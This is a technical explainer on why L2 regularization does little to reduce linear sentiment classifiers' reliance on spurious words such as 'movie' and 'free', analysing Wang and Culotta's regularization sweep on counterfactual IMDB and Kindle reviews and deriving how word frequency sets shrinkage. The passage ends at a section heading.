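# Why L2 regularization does little to remove a classifier's reliance on spurious features that are highly correlated with the labels

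## Linear text classifiers, spurious words and the L2 penalty

A text classifier sorts documents into classes, such as positive and negative reviews or toxic and harmless comments. Developers train it on documents whose classes they already know. Any word that is correlated with a class in those documents can influence the predictions, even if the word has nothing to do with what the class means. A classifier that relies on such a word may do well on new documents of the same kind but fail on documents where the correlation no longer holds.

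L2 regularization penalizes large weights during training. It does little to reduce a linear classifier's reliance on spurious words that are highly correlated with the classes, though it is a standard technique and people often expect it to help. Wang and Culotta (2021), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, varied the strength of the penalty over a ten-thousand-fold range, and no setting beat the default by more than 2 percentage points on reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment.

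### Words, weights and predictions

The classifiers discussed here represent each document as a vector x with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, 1 if the document contains the word and 0 if it does not. This representation, called a bag of words, discards word order. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) used vectors with 2,388 entries for IMDB film reviews.

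Logistic regression gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word counts towards the positive class and negative if it counts against it. The classifier's output, written w·x, is the sum of the weights of the words in the document. The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)) turns this output into a probability of the positive class. The probability is above one half exactly when the output is positive, so the sign of the output determines the prediction. Most implementations also add a constant, the intercept, which the formulas below omit.

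One of Wang and Culotta's classifiers wrongly labeled the review "Really good movie" as negative. The weights of "good" (0.231) and "movie" (−0.236) added up to −0.005. "Movie" had a negative weight because, in that dataset, reviewers who wrote "film" tended to give high ratings and reviewers who wrote "movie" tended to give low ones.

### Spurious and core features

A spurious feature is an input feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation can fail in other data. The word "movie" is an example, because nothing about it makes a review unfavourable. Spurious features are also commonly called "shortcuts", which *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) defines as features that predict the label during training but not at test time. The word "good", by contrast, is a core feature, which determines the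 label and keeps the same relation to it across datasets. Some papers call such features causal, genuine or stable.

The recurring example in this literature is "Spielberg", which appears in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020). Many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, so his name is correlated with the positive class, although nobody would mark a review as positive merely because it mentions him. If he makes a bad film, the classifier may label its reviews positive. Spurious words can also outweigh core ones. In the same classifier, "Seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure". Wang and colleagues likewise report a weight of 0.712 for "Spielberg" and 0.576 for "interesting".

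They use a replacement test to tell core words from spurious ones. In "the film directed by Spielberg is incredibly interesting", changing "interesting" to "boring" flips the sentiment, but changing "Spielberg" to "Kevin" does not. The test requires human judgement because correlation alone does not show which kind a word is. Two annotators applied it to the words the classifier weighted heavily and found that most were spurious, with 166 spurious and 65 core words in the IMDB data, and 118 spurious and 76 core words in a set of Amazon Kindle book reviews.

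The other standard example comes from Kindle reviews, where "free" is frequent in negative reviews such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Wang and Culotta report a weight of −1.41 for "free". The sentence is negative because of "boring", and "free" only appears alongside it, but the weight on "free" also lowers the score of every favourable review that says the book was free.

### The training objective

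Training chooses the weights that minimize

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

where n is the number of training documents, the label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The quantity yᵢ w·xᵢ is the margin of document i, which is positive when the prediction is correct.

The first term is the average logistic loss. For a single document, the loss is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. So if some set of weights classifies every training document correctly, scaling those weights up always lowers the loss. The IMDB data has 2,388 words and only 1,707 training reviews, so such weights very probably exist. Without the second term, the weights would then grow without limit during training.

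The second term is the L2 penalty. A weight of −1.41 adds about λ/2 × 1.99 to the objective whether it belongs to "free" or to "terrible", because the penalty depends only on the size of the weight, not on whether the feature is spurious or core. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the ordinary penalty as a guard against overfitting that applies to all features.

The multiplier λ is the penalty strength, and a larger λ shrinks the weights more. Experiments often report a different number, C, because that is the setting in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, the program applies an L2 penalty by default with C = 1, and smaller values of C mean stronger regularization. The development version of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* page replaces C with a parameter alpha = 1/C and writes the penalty out as 0.5 × alpha/n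 × ‖w‖², next to a loss averaged over n documents. Matching this with the objective above gives

λ = 1/(Cn)

For C = 0.01 and the 1,707 IMDB training reviews, λ is 1/17.07, or about 0.059. The default C = 1 gives a λ a hundred times smaller. The same C also gives a smaller λ on a larger dataset. With the 10,000 training sentences in Wang and Culotta's Kindle data, C = 0.01 gives a λ of 0.01.

### What ridge regression was for

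Hoerl and Kennard (1970) proposed the L2 penalty in *Ridge Regression* for linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a class. They wanted to address the unstable weights that ordinary least squares produces when the inputs are strongly correlated with one another. These weights can be far too large, or have signs that make no sense for the physical or chemical process behind the data.

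Their analysis starts from the least-squares solution (X′X)⁻¹X′y, where the matrix X holds the inputs, scaled so that X′X is their correlation matrix, and y holds the numbers to predict. The eigenvalues d₁, d₂, … of X′X measure how much the data spread out along each of their main directions. If the noise has variance σ², the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights is σ² Σ 1/dᵢ. Two uncorrelated inputs have eigenvalues 1 and 1, which gives an expected error of 2σ². Two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 have eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, which raises the error to about 100σ². Such data contain almost no information about which of the two inputs y depends on.

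Ridge regression adds a positive number k to the diagonal of X′X and estimates the weights as (X′X + kI)⁻¹X′y. This is the same as minimizing the squared error plus k times the sum of squared weights. With k = 0.1, the error due to noise in the second example falls from about 100σ² to about 1.3σ². However, the estimates become biased, meaning that they differ systematically from the true weights. Hoerl and Kennard prove that some positive k always gives a smaller total error than k = 0, because as k rises from zero, the error due to noise falls immediately while the squared bias barely changes at first.

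The theorem concerns the distance to the weights that generated the training data. For a review classifier, the corresponding target is the set of weights that predicts best in the population the training reviews came from. If negative reviews in that population mention "free" more often, even among reviews that are otherwise alike, the target includes a negative weight for "free". This makes it the wrong target for a classifier meant to work elsewhere, even if it is estimated more stably.

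### Accidental and real associations

One reason to expect the L2 penalty to help is that reliance on a spurious word looks like overfitting, and sometimes it is. Suppose a neutral word occurs in five reviews of a balanced dataset. The chance that all five belong to the same class is 1 in 16, so among 500 such words, about 31 would look like perfect predictors of sentiment by luck alone. More data would remove these associations. Once each word has occurred in 500 reviews, its share of positive reviews will usually lie between 45 and 55 per cent. Shrinking the weights of rare words is a sensible response to such chance associations.

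"Spielberg", by contrast, goes with positive reviews because his films tend to please reviewers, and a larger sample from the same population would only measure that association more precisely. Wang and Culotta's results suggest that many of the spurious words in their data are of this second kind. When they retrained their classifiers to reduce the weights of spurious words, accuracy on ordinary test reviews fell slightly, which they attribute to the same correlations holding in those reviews. If the associations had been accidents of the training sample, reducing the weights should not have lowered accuracy.

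There is also a more theoretical reason to hope that regularization could help. In *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, Chennuru Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022) describe the idea that the bias from a small sample may resemble the bias from a change of distribution, so a remedy for one could also work for the other. They point to work on distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible distributions. For a broad class of such sets, this is equivalent to penalizing the norm of the weights. But this protects only against distributions in the set, and a set of mild perturbations need not include one in which "free" becomes associated with the opposite label.

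Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, makes the analogy exact for one model. Let an outcome be Y = Xa + E, where a holds the true causal effects of the inputs and E is everything else. Least squares estimates a with an error that depends on the covariance between X and E. In a small sample, that covariance differs from zero by chance. If a hidden common cause drives both X and E, it differs from zero even with infinite data. Janzing shows that when the hidden causes enter the inputs and the outcome through random mixing, the errors from chance and from hidden causes follow the same distribution, so ridge regression reduces both. Janzing asks readers not to repeat this conclusion without its strong assumptions, and words in reviews may not behave like random mixtures of hidden causes. Even within a similar linear model, Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues find that the best penalty for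 causal learning can be stronger or weaker than the best one for prediction, depending on how the hidden causes align with the causal effects.

Even where the analogy holds, λ is hard to choose in practice. Developers normally use cross-validation, training with different values of λ on part of the data and keeping the one that predicts best on the rest. The held-out part has the same real associations as the training part, so reducing reliance on them doesn't improve the score. Janzing calls cross-validation pointless for this purpose and has to estimate the strength of the hidden causes by other means.

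Some also hope that an L2 penalty will reduce neural networks' reliance on spurious features. The penalty usually takes the form of weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), image classifiers relied less on a shortcut at intermediate strengths of weight decay, but they never stopped relying on one that predicted the label perfectly.

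### Measuring reliance

A penalty makes a classifier less dependent on a spurious word only if it reduces the size of that word's weight relative to the core word's. Halving both weights in "Really good movie" changes the output from −0.005 to −0.0025, and the prediction is as wrong as before. Relative reliance is the size of the spurious feature's weight times the feature's scale, divided by the same product for the core feature. The scale is how large the feature's values are, which is 1 for a word indicator. Relative reliance is therefore 0.236/0.231, or 1.02, for "movie" against "good", and 1.24 for "Spielberg" against "interesting".

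Reliance on spurious words affects two kinds of accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, where a spurious word still helps predict the label. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share on data where the link between the word and the label is broken or reversed. For sentiment classifiers, researchers often measure out-of-distribution accuracy on a counterfactual test set, which people create by editing each test review as little as possible to flip its correct label. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me". "Free" stays while the label changes, so if 80 per cent of the original test reviews containing "free" were negative, 80 per cent of their edited versions are positive. The accuracy of Wang and Culotta's ordinary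 classifiers dropped by 10 to 37 percentage points on test sets of this kind.

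## Accuracy on edited reviews as the penalty is varied

An appendix to the preprint of Wang and Culotta's paper reports the main experiment on this question. They trained logistic regression classifiers on the unedited training texts of three datasets, with C set to 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and measured each classifier's accuracy on ordinary and counterfactual test texts.

### The datasets and how people edited them

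Two of the datasets come from a collection of IMDB film reviews introduced in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) to train and test classifiers that depend less on spurious words. The researchers left out the longest fifth of the reviews, drew 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rewrite them. Each review went to two workers, who were told to reverse its label, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every rewrite and rejected about 2 per cent because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews they accepted neither version. For each of the others they kept one version at random, which left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

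Many edits replaced one descriptive word with another, such as "fascinating" with "expected". Others inserted a qualifier, changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, or put quotation marks around praise to make it sarcastic. Two workers given the same review often changed different parts of it. On average, both had edited about 26 per cent of the positions that either had edited, and only 16 per cent in the longest reviews. The unedited words in a long review are therefore probably not all neutral.

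Wang and Culotta call the set of whole reviews IMDB-L. They also made a set of single sentences, IMDB-S. To make it, they trained a classifier to find words strongly correlated with either class, split the reviews into sentences and kept the sentences that contained at least one of those words. Each sentence was given its review's label, which was correct for 484 of the 500 sentences they checked by hand. IMDB-S has 8,173 training sentences and 2,245 ordinary test sentences. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), which reused the data, gives the size of the edited test set as 2,381 sentences. If a worker left a sentence unchanged, it can appear in both test sets with opposite labels, which limits any classifier's accuracy on the two sets combined.

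The third dataset contains sentences from Amazon reviews of Kindle books. Reviews with 4 or 5 stars count as positive and those with 1 or 2 stars as negative. The dataset has 10,000 training texts and 500 test texts, with each set split evenly between the classes. Wang and Culotta edited the test texts themselves, again changing as little as possible.

### Why accuracy can fall below one half

Guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent on a balanced test set. A classifier can do worse on edited texts because most of each text is unchanged. When an editor makes a negative text positive, the classifier's output is u + e, where u is the total weight of the unchanged words and e is the total weight of the words the editor put in. The prediction is correct only if u + e is positive. If the unchanged words are typical of negative reviews, u is negative, and e has to be large enough to outweigh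 it. In "This was a free book that sounded interesting to me", "free" alone contributes −1.41. Unless other words add positive weight, "interesting" needs a weight above 1.41 for the classifier to get the sentence right.

A classifier that gave the edited words no weight would assign the same label to both versions of a review. It would be wrong about the edited version whenever it was right about the original, so if it were 85 per cent accurate on the originals, it would be 15 per cent accurate on the edited reviews. An accuracy below 50 per cent on the edited reviews means that the unedited words outweigh the edited ones in most of those reviews.

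To test whether the unedited words carry information about the label, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, trained classifiers on the remaining text and tested them on complete original reviews. A linear support vector machine (SVM), another kind of linear classifier, reached 57.8 per cent accuracy, and naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, reached 59.1 per cent. With 488 test reviews, both results are more than three standard errors above chance, although the remaining text was compatible with either label. The words with the largest weights in a linear SVM included "romantic" on the positive side and "horror" on the negative side. Both name a genre, and the workers had no reason to edit them.

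Some errors on edited reviews have causes other than spurious words. A bag of words captures little of the sarcasm in quotation marks, and an inserted word may be too rare in the training data to get much weight. Still, the same type of classifier reaches 86.9 per cent accuracy on the edited IMDB-L reviews when its training data include edited reviews, so it can learn to handle most of the edits.

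### The results

The table gives accuracy in per cent for each value of C. The penalty is strongest in the top row.

| C | IMDB-L, original | IMDB-L, edited | IMDB-S, original | IMDB-S, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.5 | 57.8 | 68.9 | 55.4 | 82.6 | 40.8 |
| 0.1 | 81.1 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 59.5 | 88.4 | 45.2 |
| 1 (default) | 81.6 | 61.5 | 71.1 | 60.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
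| 10 | 80.9 | 61.7 | 66.8 | 59.8 | 85.6 | 53.4 |
| 100 | 79.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 57.3 | 84.6 | 52.0 |

On the edited texts, a weaker penalty improves accuracy over the default by at most 0.2 points on IMDB-L and 2.0 points on Kindle, while the default is best on IMDB-S. No stronger penalty improves on the default. C = 0.01 is the worst setting on all three edited test sets, with accuracy below the default by 3.7 points on IMDB-L, 5.1 on IMDB-S and 10.6 on Kindle.

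Wang and Culotta describe the differences on the counterfactual data as minor in their main text. That is fair for IMDB-L, where all five settings lie within 4 points, but on Kindle accuracy ranges from 40.8 to 53.4 per cent. In their appendix they report, more precisely, that choosing C carefully gives minor improvements over the default, within 2 points. A bad choice can lower accuracy by much more.

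At C = 0.01, the Kindle classifier had the most training texts and therefore the smallest λ of the three, yet it lost the most accuracy on edited texts.

The difference between the two accuracies is a poor measure of robustness here. On IMDB-S, accuracy on edited sentences falls by 3.2 points between C = 1 and C = 100, yet the difference shrinks from 10.6 to 7.0 points, only because accuracy on ordinary sentences falls by more.

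Adding the two accuracies is more informative for IMDB-L and Kindle, where each test text has exactly one edited version. If the classifier gives both versions the same label, it gets exactly one of them right. If it changes the label, it gets both right or both wrong. The sum minus 100 per cent is therefore the share of pairs where the prediction changes correctly with the edit, minus the share where it changes in the wrong direction.

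For Kindle, this amount is 23.4 points at C = 0.01, 33.6 at 0.1, 40.2 at the default of 1, 39.0 at 10 and 36.6 at 100. Going from the default to C = 10 raised accuracy by 2 points on the edited texts but lowered it by 3.2 points on the originals, so there was no net increase in correct responses to the edits. For IMDB-L, the amount is also highest at the default, at 43.1 points, compared with 42.6 at C = 10 and 37.3 at C = 0.01. The strong penalty at C = 0.01 made both classifiers respond less to the words that people had changed.

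### Which differences exceed chance

With about 500 test texts, some of these differences could come from the particular texts in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for evaluations of language models, and they apply equally to simpler classifiers. If a classifier gets a share s of n independent test items right, the standard error of its accuracy is

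√(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points for both the 61.5 per cent accuracy on 488 edited IMDB-L reviews and the 51.4 per cent accuracy on 500 edited Kindle texts. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or a little over 4 points, in each direction.

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two classifiers tested on separate samples is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 3.1 points here, so a difference would have to exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling noise. The Kindle loss at C = 0.01 is well above this threshold, and the 6.2-point loss at C = 0.1 is just above it. The 3.7-point loss on IMDB-L and both gains fall below it.

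This test is stricter than necessary, because all five classifiers saw the same test texts. A text that two classifiers both get right or both get wrong adds nothing to the difference in their accuracies. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the differences on individual items. When each answer is either right or wrong, this standard error is roughly √m/n, where n is the number of texts and m is the number that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. Wang and Culotta report only total accuracies, so m is unknown, but we can calculate how small it would need to be.

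The gain of 0.2 points on IMDB-L is a single review (301 correct instead of 300), which isn't significant for any value of m, the number of texts that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. The gain on Kindle is 10 texts out of 500, which would be significant only if m were at most about 25. Even then, the gain would be somewhat inflated, because C = 10 is the best of several settings compared on those same texts. The loss on IMDB-L at C = 0.01 is 18 reviews, which would be significant if m were below about 85. The loss on Kindle is 53 texts, which is significant even if m is the whole test set.

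IMDB-S has more test items, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point for 60.5 per cent on 2,381 sentences. But the sentences come from at most 488 reviews, and sentences from the same review may share a topic, a writer and an error in the inherited label. Miller shows that ignoring such clusters can make standard errors far too small, by a factor of three in one reading-comprehension test. If all the sentences from a review were right or wrong together, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, as for whole reviews. The 5.1-point loss at C = 0.01 is clear if the sentences are independent and uncertain if they are completely dependent, and they are probably partly dependent.

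C = 0.01 had the lowest accuracy on all three edited test sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though IMDB-L and IMDB-S share their reviews and so are not independent. There is good evidence that a strong penalty lowers accuracy on Kindle and weaker evidence that it does on the IMDB reviews. There is no good evidence that any setting improves on the default.

### Choosing C by ordinary accuracy

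Accuracy on the original test texts is highest at C = 1 for IMDB-L, 0.1 for IMDB-S and 1 for Kindle. Accuracy on the edited texts is highest at C = 10, 1 and 10, respectively. In each dataset, choosing C by accuracy on the original texts therefore gives a penalty ten times stronger than the one that does best on the edited texts. The stronger penalty lowers accuracy on the edited texts by only 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 points, so the pattern could be partly chance.

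However, there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that, for ridge regression under certain conditions on the data, the λ with the lowest in-distribution error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases the learned spurious correlation.

Two other experiments with tuned classifiers gave similarly poor results on edited reviews. Kaushik and colleagues tuned their SVM by grid search on validation data. When trained on 1,707 original reviews, it reached 80.0 per cent accuracy on original IMDB reviews and 51.0 per cent on edited ones. When trained on 19,000, it reached 87.8 and 60.9 per cent. The extra data improved accuracy on edited reviews by about 10 points, far more than any choice of C in the sweep, perhaps because it removed some accidental associations. Accuracy was still 27 points lower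 on edited reviews than on original ones.

Wang and colleagues later tuned an ordinary L2 penalty for bag-of-words classifiers and averaged accuracy over ten runs with different random seeds. On IMDB, the classifiers scored 84.5 per cent on ordinary reviews and 56.7 per cent on edited ones. The first figure is higher than at any setting in the earlier sweep, and the second is lower. On Kindle, they scored 85.3 per cent on ordinary reviews and 41.2 per cent on edited ones. The Kindle figure for edited reviews varied by 4.8 points either way between runs, more than twice the largest gain in the sweep.

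### The proposed explanation and the limits of the sweep

Wang and Culotta explain the small gains by saying that "many spurious features have very high correlations with the classes", so regularization cannot reduce their influence enough. This is plausible, but the sweep does not test it. A test would have to vary the strength of the correlation, or compare how the weights of strongly and weakly correlated spurious words change with C. The same accuracies could arise if the penalty did shrink the weights of spurious words but shrank those of core words at least as much. They could also arise partly because the classifier never learned useful weights for many of the words the editors inserted.

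The sweep covers only sentiment classification by logistic regression on bags of words, with five values of C, each ten times the last. A value between two of these might do slightly better. In the same appendix, Wang and Culotta tested an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order, but did not vary its penalty. It reached 64.2 per cent accuracy on the edited Kindle texts, 12.8 points more than logistic regression with the default penalty, so the choice of model mattered more than any choice of C.

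Results can also differ with other penalties and datasets. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which logistic regression was trained to predict income from Californian census data and tested on data from Texas. It used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. As a weaker penalty let in more features, accuracy in California kept rising, but accuracy in Texas peaked at about 101 features and then declined. A stronger penalty than the one that was best for California therefore improved accuracy in Texas, although the experiment tested a change of state, not a deliberate reversal of labels.

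The largest gap in Wang and Culotta's evidence is that they do not report how individual weights changed with C. They give weights for words such as "free" and "movie" only from their main experiment, which used a fixed penalty. Their accuracies therefore do not show whether a stronger penalty shrank the weight of "free" more or less than that of "boring", which determines the classifier's relative reliance on the two words.

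## How the penalty sets the weight of each word

Wang and Culotta's sweep did not test their explanation that high correlations protect spurious words from the penalty. We can check much of it by calculation, though, since the training objective determines every word's weight. The explanation is half right, because the penalty shrinks a word's weight less if the word has a large covariance with the label, and that covariance depends on both how often the word occurs and how reliably it indicates a class.

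### The condition at the optimum

Let tᵢ be 1 if document i is positive and 0 if it is negative. The classifier's predicted probability that the document is positive is sigmoid(w·xᵢ), where sigmoid is the logistic function. The residual rᵢ = tᵢ − sigmoid(w·xᵢ) is the difference between the label and this probability. If the predicted probability is 0.9, the residual is 0.1 for a positive document and −0.9 for a negative one.

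At the minimum of the training objective, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero. The loss contributes −(1/n) Σ xᵢⱼrᵢ to the derivative for word j, and the penalty contributes λwⱼ. Therefore

λwⱼ = (1/n) Σ xᵢⱼrᵢ

The entry xᵢⱼ is 1 only if document i contains word j, so the sum runs over the residuals of the documents that contain the word. If the classifier also has an intercept without a penalty, the residuals of all the documents add up to zero, and the right-hand side is exactly the covariance between the word and the residual. In other words, it is the covariance with the label that the current predictions don't yet account for. (According to the documentation of scikit-learn, its liblinear solver penalizes the intercept like any other weight, which makes little difference when the classes are balanced.)

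Since λ = 1/(Cn), the condition can also be written as

wⱼ = C × (sum of the residuals of the documents that contain word j)

At the default C = 1, a word's weight equals this sum. The weight of "free" is −1.41, so the predicted probabilities for the training sentences containing "free" add up to 1.41 more than the number of those sentences that are positive. The penalty has hardly affected the fit for this word. If 40 out of 200 such sentences were positive, for example, the probabilities would add up to 41.41.

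At C = 0.01, a weight of −1.41 would require residuals that add up to −141. The weight has to shrink, but as it does, the predictions for sentences with "free" get worse and their residuals grow, until the weight equals C times the sum of the residuals. A word that still helps predict the labels therefore keeps some of its weight.

The condition also limits the size of each weight. No residual exceeds 1, so a positive weight is at most C times the number of positive documents that contain the word. At C = 0.01, a word that occurs in 50 positive documents and no negative ones cannot have a weight above 0.5. For a word that occurs in 900 positive documents and 100 negative ones, the limit is 9, although the word is a less reliable sign of the class.

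### Shrinking all weights equally changes no predictions

Halving both weights in "Really good movie" did not change the prediction. More generally, multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights and its intercept by the same positive number does not change the sign of any output. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the length of the weight vector therefore affects the logistic loss but not the error rate. For example, halving the weights and intercept reduces an output of 2 to 1 and the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.73, but the document stays in the positive class.

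If the penalty shrank every weight by the same proportion, accuracy would be the same at every C. But accuracy on the edited Kindle texts varied widely with C, so the penalty must have shrunk some weights more than others.

### The limit of a strong penalty

As λ grows, all the weights approach zero, and in a balanced dataset every predicted probability approaches one half. The residuals then approach ½ for positive documents and −½ for negative ones, whatever words the documents contain. Putting these values into the condition gives

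λwⱼ ≈ (1/n) Σ xᵢⱼ(tᵢ − ½) = ¼(mⱼ⁺ − mⱼ⁻)

where mⱼ⁺ and mⱼ⁻ are the shares of positive and negative documents that contain word j. The right-hand side is the word's covariance with the label. The vector of differences mⱼ⁺ − mⱼ⁻ is the class-mean difference, so under a very strong penalty the weights are proportional to it. They are tiny, but their overall size does not affect predictions.

To see what is lost on the way to this limit, we can use the approximation sigmoid(z) ≈ ½ + z/4, which is accurate for small outputs. The condition becomes

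λwⱼ ≈ cⱼ − ¼ Σₖ Mⱼₖwₖ

where cⱼ is the word's covariance with the label and Mⱼₖ is the share of documents that contain both word j and word k. The sum corrects for what the classifier has already learned from the words that occur alongside word j. If "free" were common in negative reviews only because it tends to appear with "boring", this correction could remove most of its weight. But the correction is proportional to the weights, so it fades as λ shrinks them. In the limit, each word's weight depends only on that word's own covariance with the label.

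Carmichael and Marron (2017) prove in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* that if the classes are equally large and the L2 penalty is strong enough (C is below a threshold), a linear SVM's weights are exactly proportional to the class-mean difference. A document contributes to the weights only if its margin is at most 1, and all documents with margins below 1 contribute equally. When the penalty is this strong, every margin is below 1, so the weights are C times the difference between the summed vectors of the two classes. If the boundary is halfway between the class means, the classifier assigns each document to the class with the nearer mean.

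Carmichael and Marron's threshold is C = 2/(mD²), where m is the number of documents in the larger class and D is the greatest distance between a positive and a negative document. For word indicators, D² is the largest number of words by which two such documents differ. With 5,000 sentences per class, as in the Kindle data, and a D² of 40, the threshold would be 0.00001, a thousandth of the smallest C in Wang and Culotta's sweep. Carmichael and Marron note that the behaviour can begin at larger values of C, but a classifier with C = 0.01 is probably still some way from the limit for its most common words.

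The class-mean difference can be a good classifier. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) studies ridge classifiers on data where each class follows a normal distribution. In one setting, the bound on the error falls as the penalty grows, and the limiting classifier, an average of the training inputs, does better than any classifier with a finite penalty. But these errors are for new data from the same distribution, and the class-mean difference includes every difference between the classes in the training data, spurious or not.

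### Common and rare words

The effect of word frequency is easiest to see in an artificial example with one word at a time. Suppose that a share p of the documents contain a word, that a share q of those documents are positive, and that the classifier has no other words and no intercept. The average residual of the documents with the word is then q − sigmoid(w), and the condition at the optimum becomes

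λw = p(q − sigmoid(w))

The table gives the solutions of the equation for a common spurious word with p = 0.10 and q = 0.9, and a rare core word with p = 0.005 and q = 1. In a dataset of 10,000 documents, the spurious word occurs in 1,000, of which 900 are positive, and the core word occurs in 50, all positive. Both words have a scale of 1, so the ratio of their weights is the relative reliance.

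| λ | C for 10,000 documents | Weight of spurious word | Weight of core word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 2.19 | 4.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2.17 | 2.82 | 0.77 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.99 | 1.18 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.22 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.025 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.039 | 0.0025 | 15.6 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

Lowering C from 1 to 0.01, which strengthens the penalty, leaves the spurious word with 57 per cent of its weight and the core word with 8 per cent. As C approaches zero, the ratio of the spurious word's weight to the core word's approaches 16, which is the ratio of their covariances with the label (0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04 for the spurious word and 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025 for the core word).

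Most of this is due to frequency. If the core word also occurred in a tenth of the documents, the ratio would be 0.41 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.76 at λ = 0.01, and it would approach 0.8 as λ increased further. A stronger penalty would still increase relative reliance on the spurious word, because it narrows the gap between the weights of a perfect predictor and a good one. But the spurious word's weight would never exceed the core word's.

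The claim that spurious words have "very high correlations with the classes" is ambiguous. It could mean that most documents containing such a word belong to one class. In the example, the core word is more highly correlated than the spurious word in this sense, yet it loses far more of its weight. The claim could also mean that the ordinary correlation coefficient between the word and the label is high over the whole dataset. That coefficient is 0.27 for the spurious word and only 0.07 for the core word, because the core word is absent from nearly all positive documents. The more highly correlated word loses less of its weight only in this second sense.

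Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive the same dependence on frequency for linear regression. When the features are uncorrelated and there is no noise, ridge regression multiplies the true weight of a 0/1 feature by

v/(v + λ)

where v = f(1 − f) is the variance of a feature that equals 1 in a share f of the observations, and λ is the penalty per observation. With λ = 0.01, a feature present in 10 per cent of the observations keeps 90 per cent of its weight, and one present in 0.5 per cent keeps 33 per cent, even if both have the same true effect.

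Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before training removes the dependence on v. It has the same effect as multiplying the feature's penalty by v, so the shrinkage factor becomes 1/(1 + λ) for every feature. In the two-word example, this would lower the limiting ratio from 16 to about 0.9.

The disadvantage is that the estimated weights become more variable, as Larsson and Wallin also find. For example, a neutral word that happens to appear in five positive reviews and no negative ones would get nearly the same weight as a core word that appears in 50 positive reviews.

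### How common spurious words are

In real data, the effect depends on whether spurious words are more common than core words. "Movie" and "free" are ordinary words that can appear in any review, whereas there are many ways to say that a book is bad, and each may be rare. Wang and Culotta do not list word frequencies, but some of their other results are relevant to this question.

Wang and Culotta retrained their classifiers with automatically generated counterfactual texts and examined the test texts that only the new classifiers got right. In the Kindle data, the weights of core words grew in size by an average of 0.315 per word, while those of non-causal words shrank by 0.109. But when the changes were added up over each text, the core words' weights grew by 0.293 and the non-causal words' weights shrank by 0.772. Wang and Culotta attribute the difference to the greater frequency of non-causal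 words. The totals are weaker evidence for this explanation than they look, because a text can contain many non-causal words even if each is rare in the dataset.

Wang and Culotta also had annotators pick out core words from the whole vocabulary. The annotators found 282 in the IMDB reviews, but only 65 of these were among the 231 words with the largest weights. For Kindle, 76 of 264 core words were among the top 194. When Wang and Culotta used these lists to generate counterfactual texts, the benefit levelled off after about 100 core words. They suggest this was probably because the remaining words were infrequent and tended to occur with other core words. This fits the idea that a few core words are common and most are rare. Some of the weights they print fit it too. "Boring" has a weight of −2.592 and "dull" has −1.881, but "unpleasant" has only −0.333 and "unimpressive" −0.462, though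 both are just as clearly negative.

There are exceptions in both directions. "Good" is a core word but very common. Spurious names such as "Spielberg" and "Seagal", which are Wang and Culotta's examples, are probably rare, so a strong penalty should shrink their weights along with those of rare core words. Whether a stronger penalty increases a classifier's overall reliance on spurious words depends on how many of the spurious and core words are rare.

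### A possible explanation for the losses at C = 0.01

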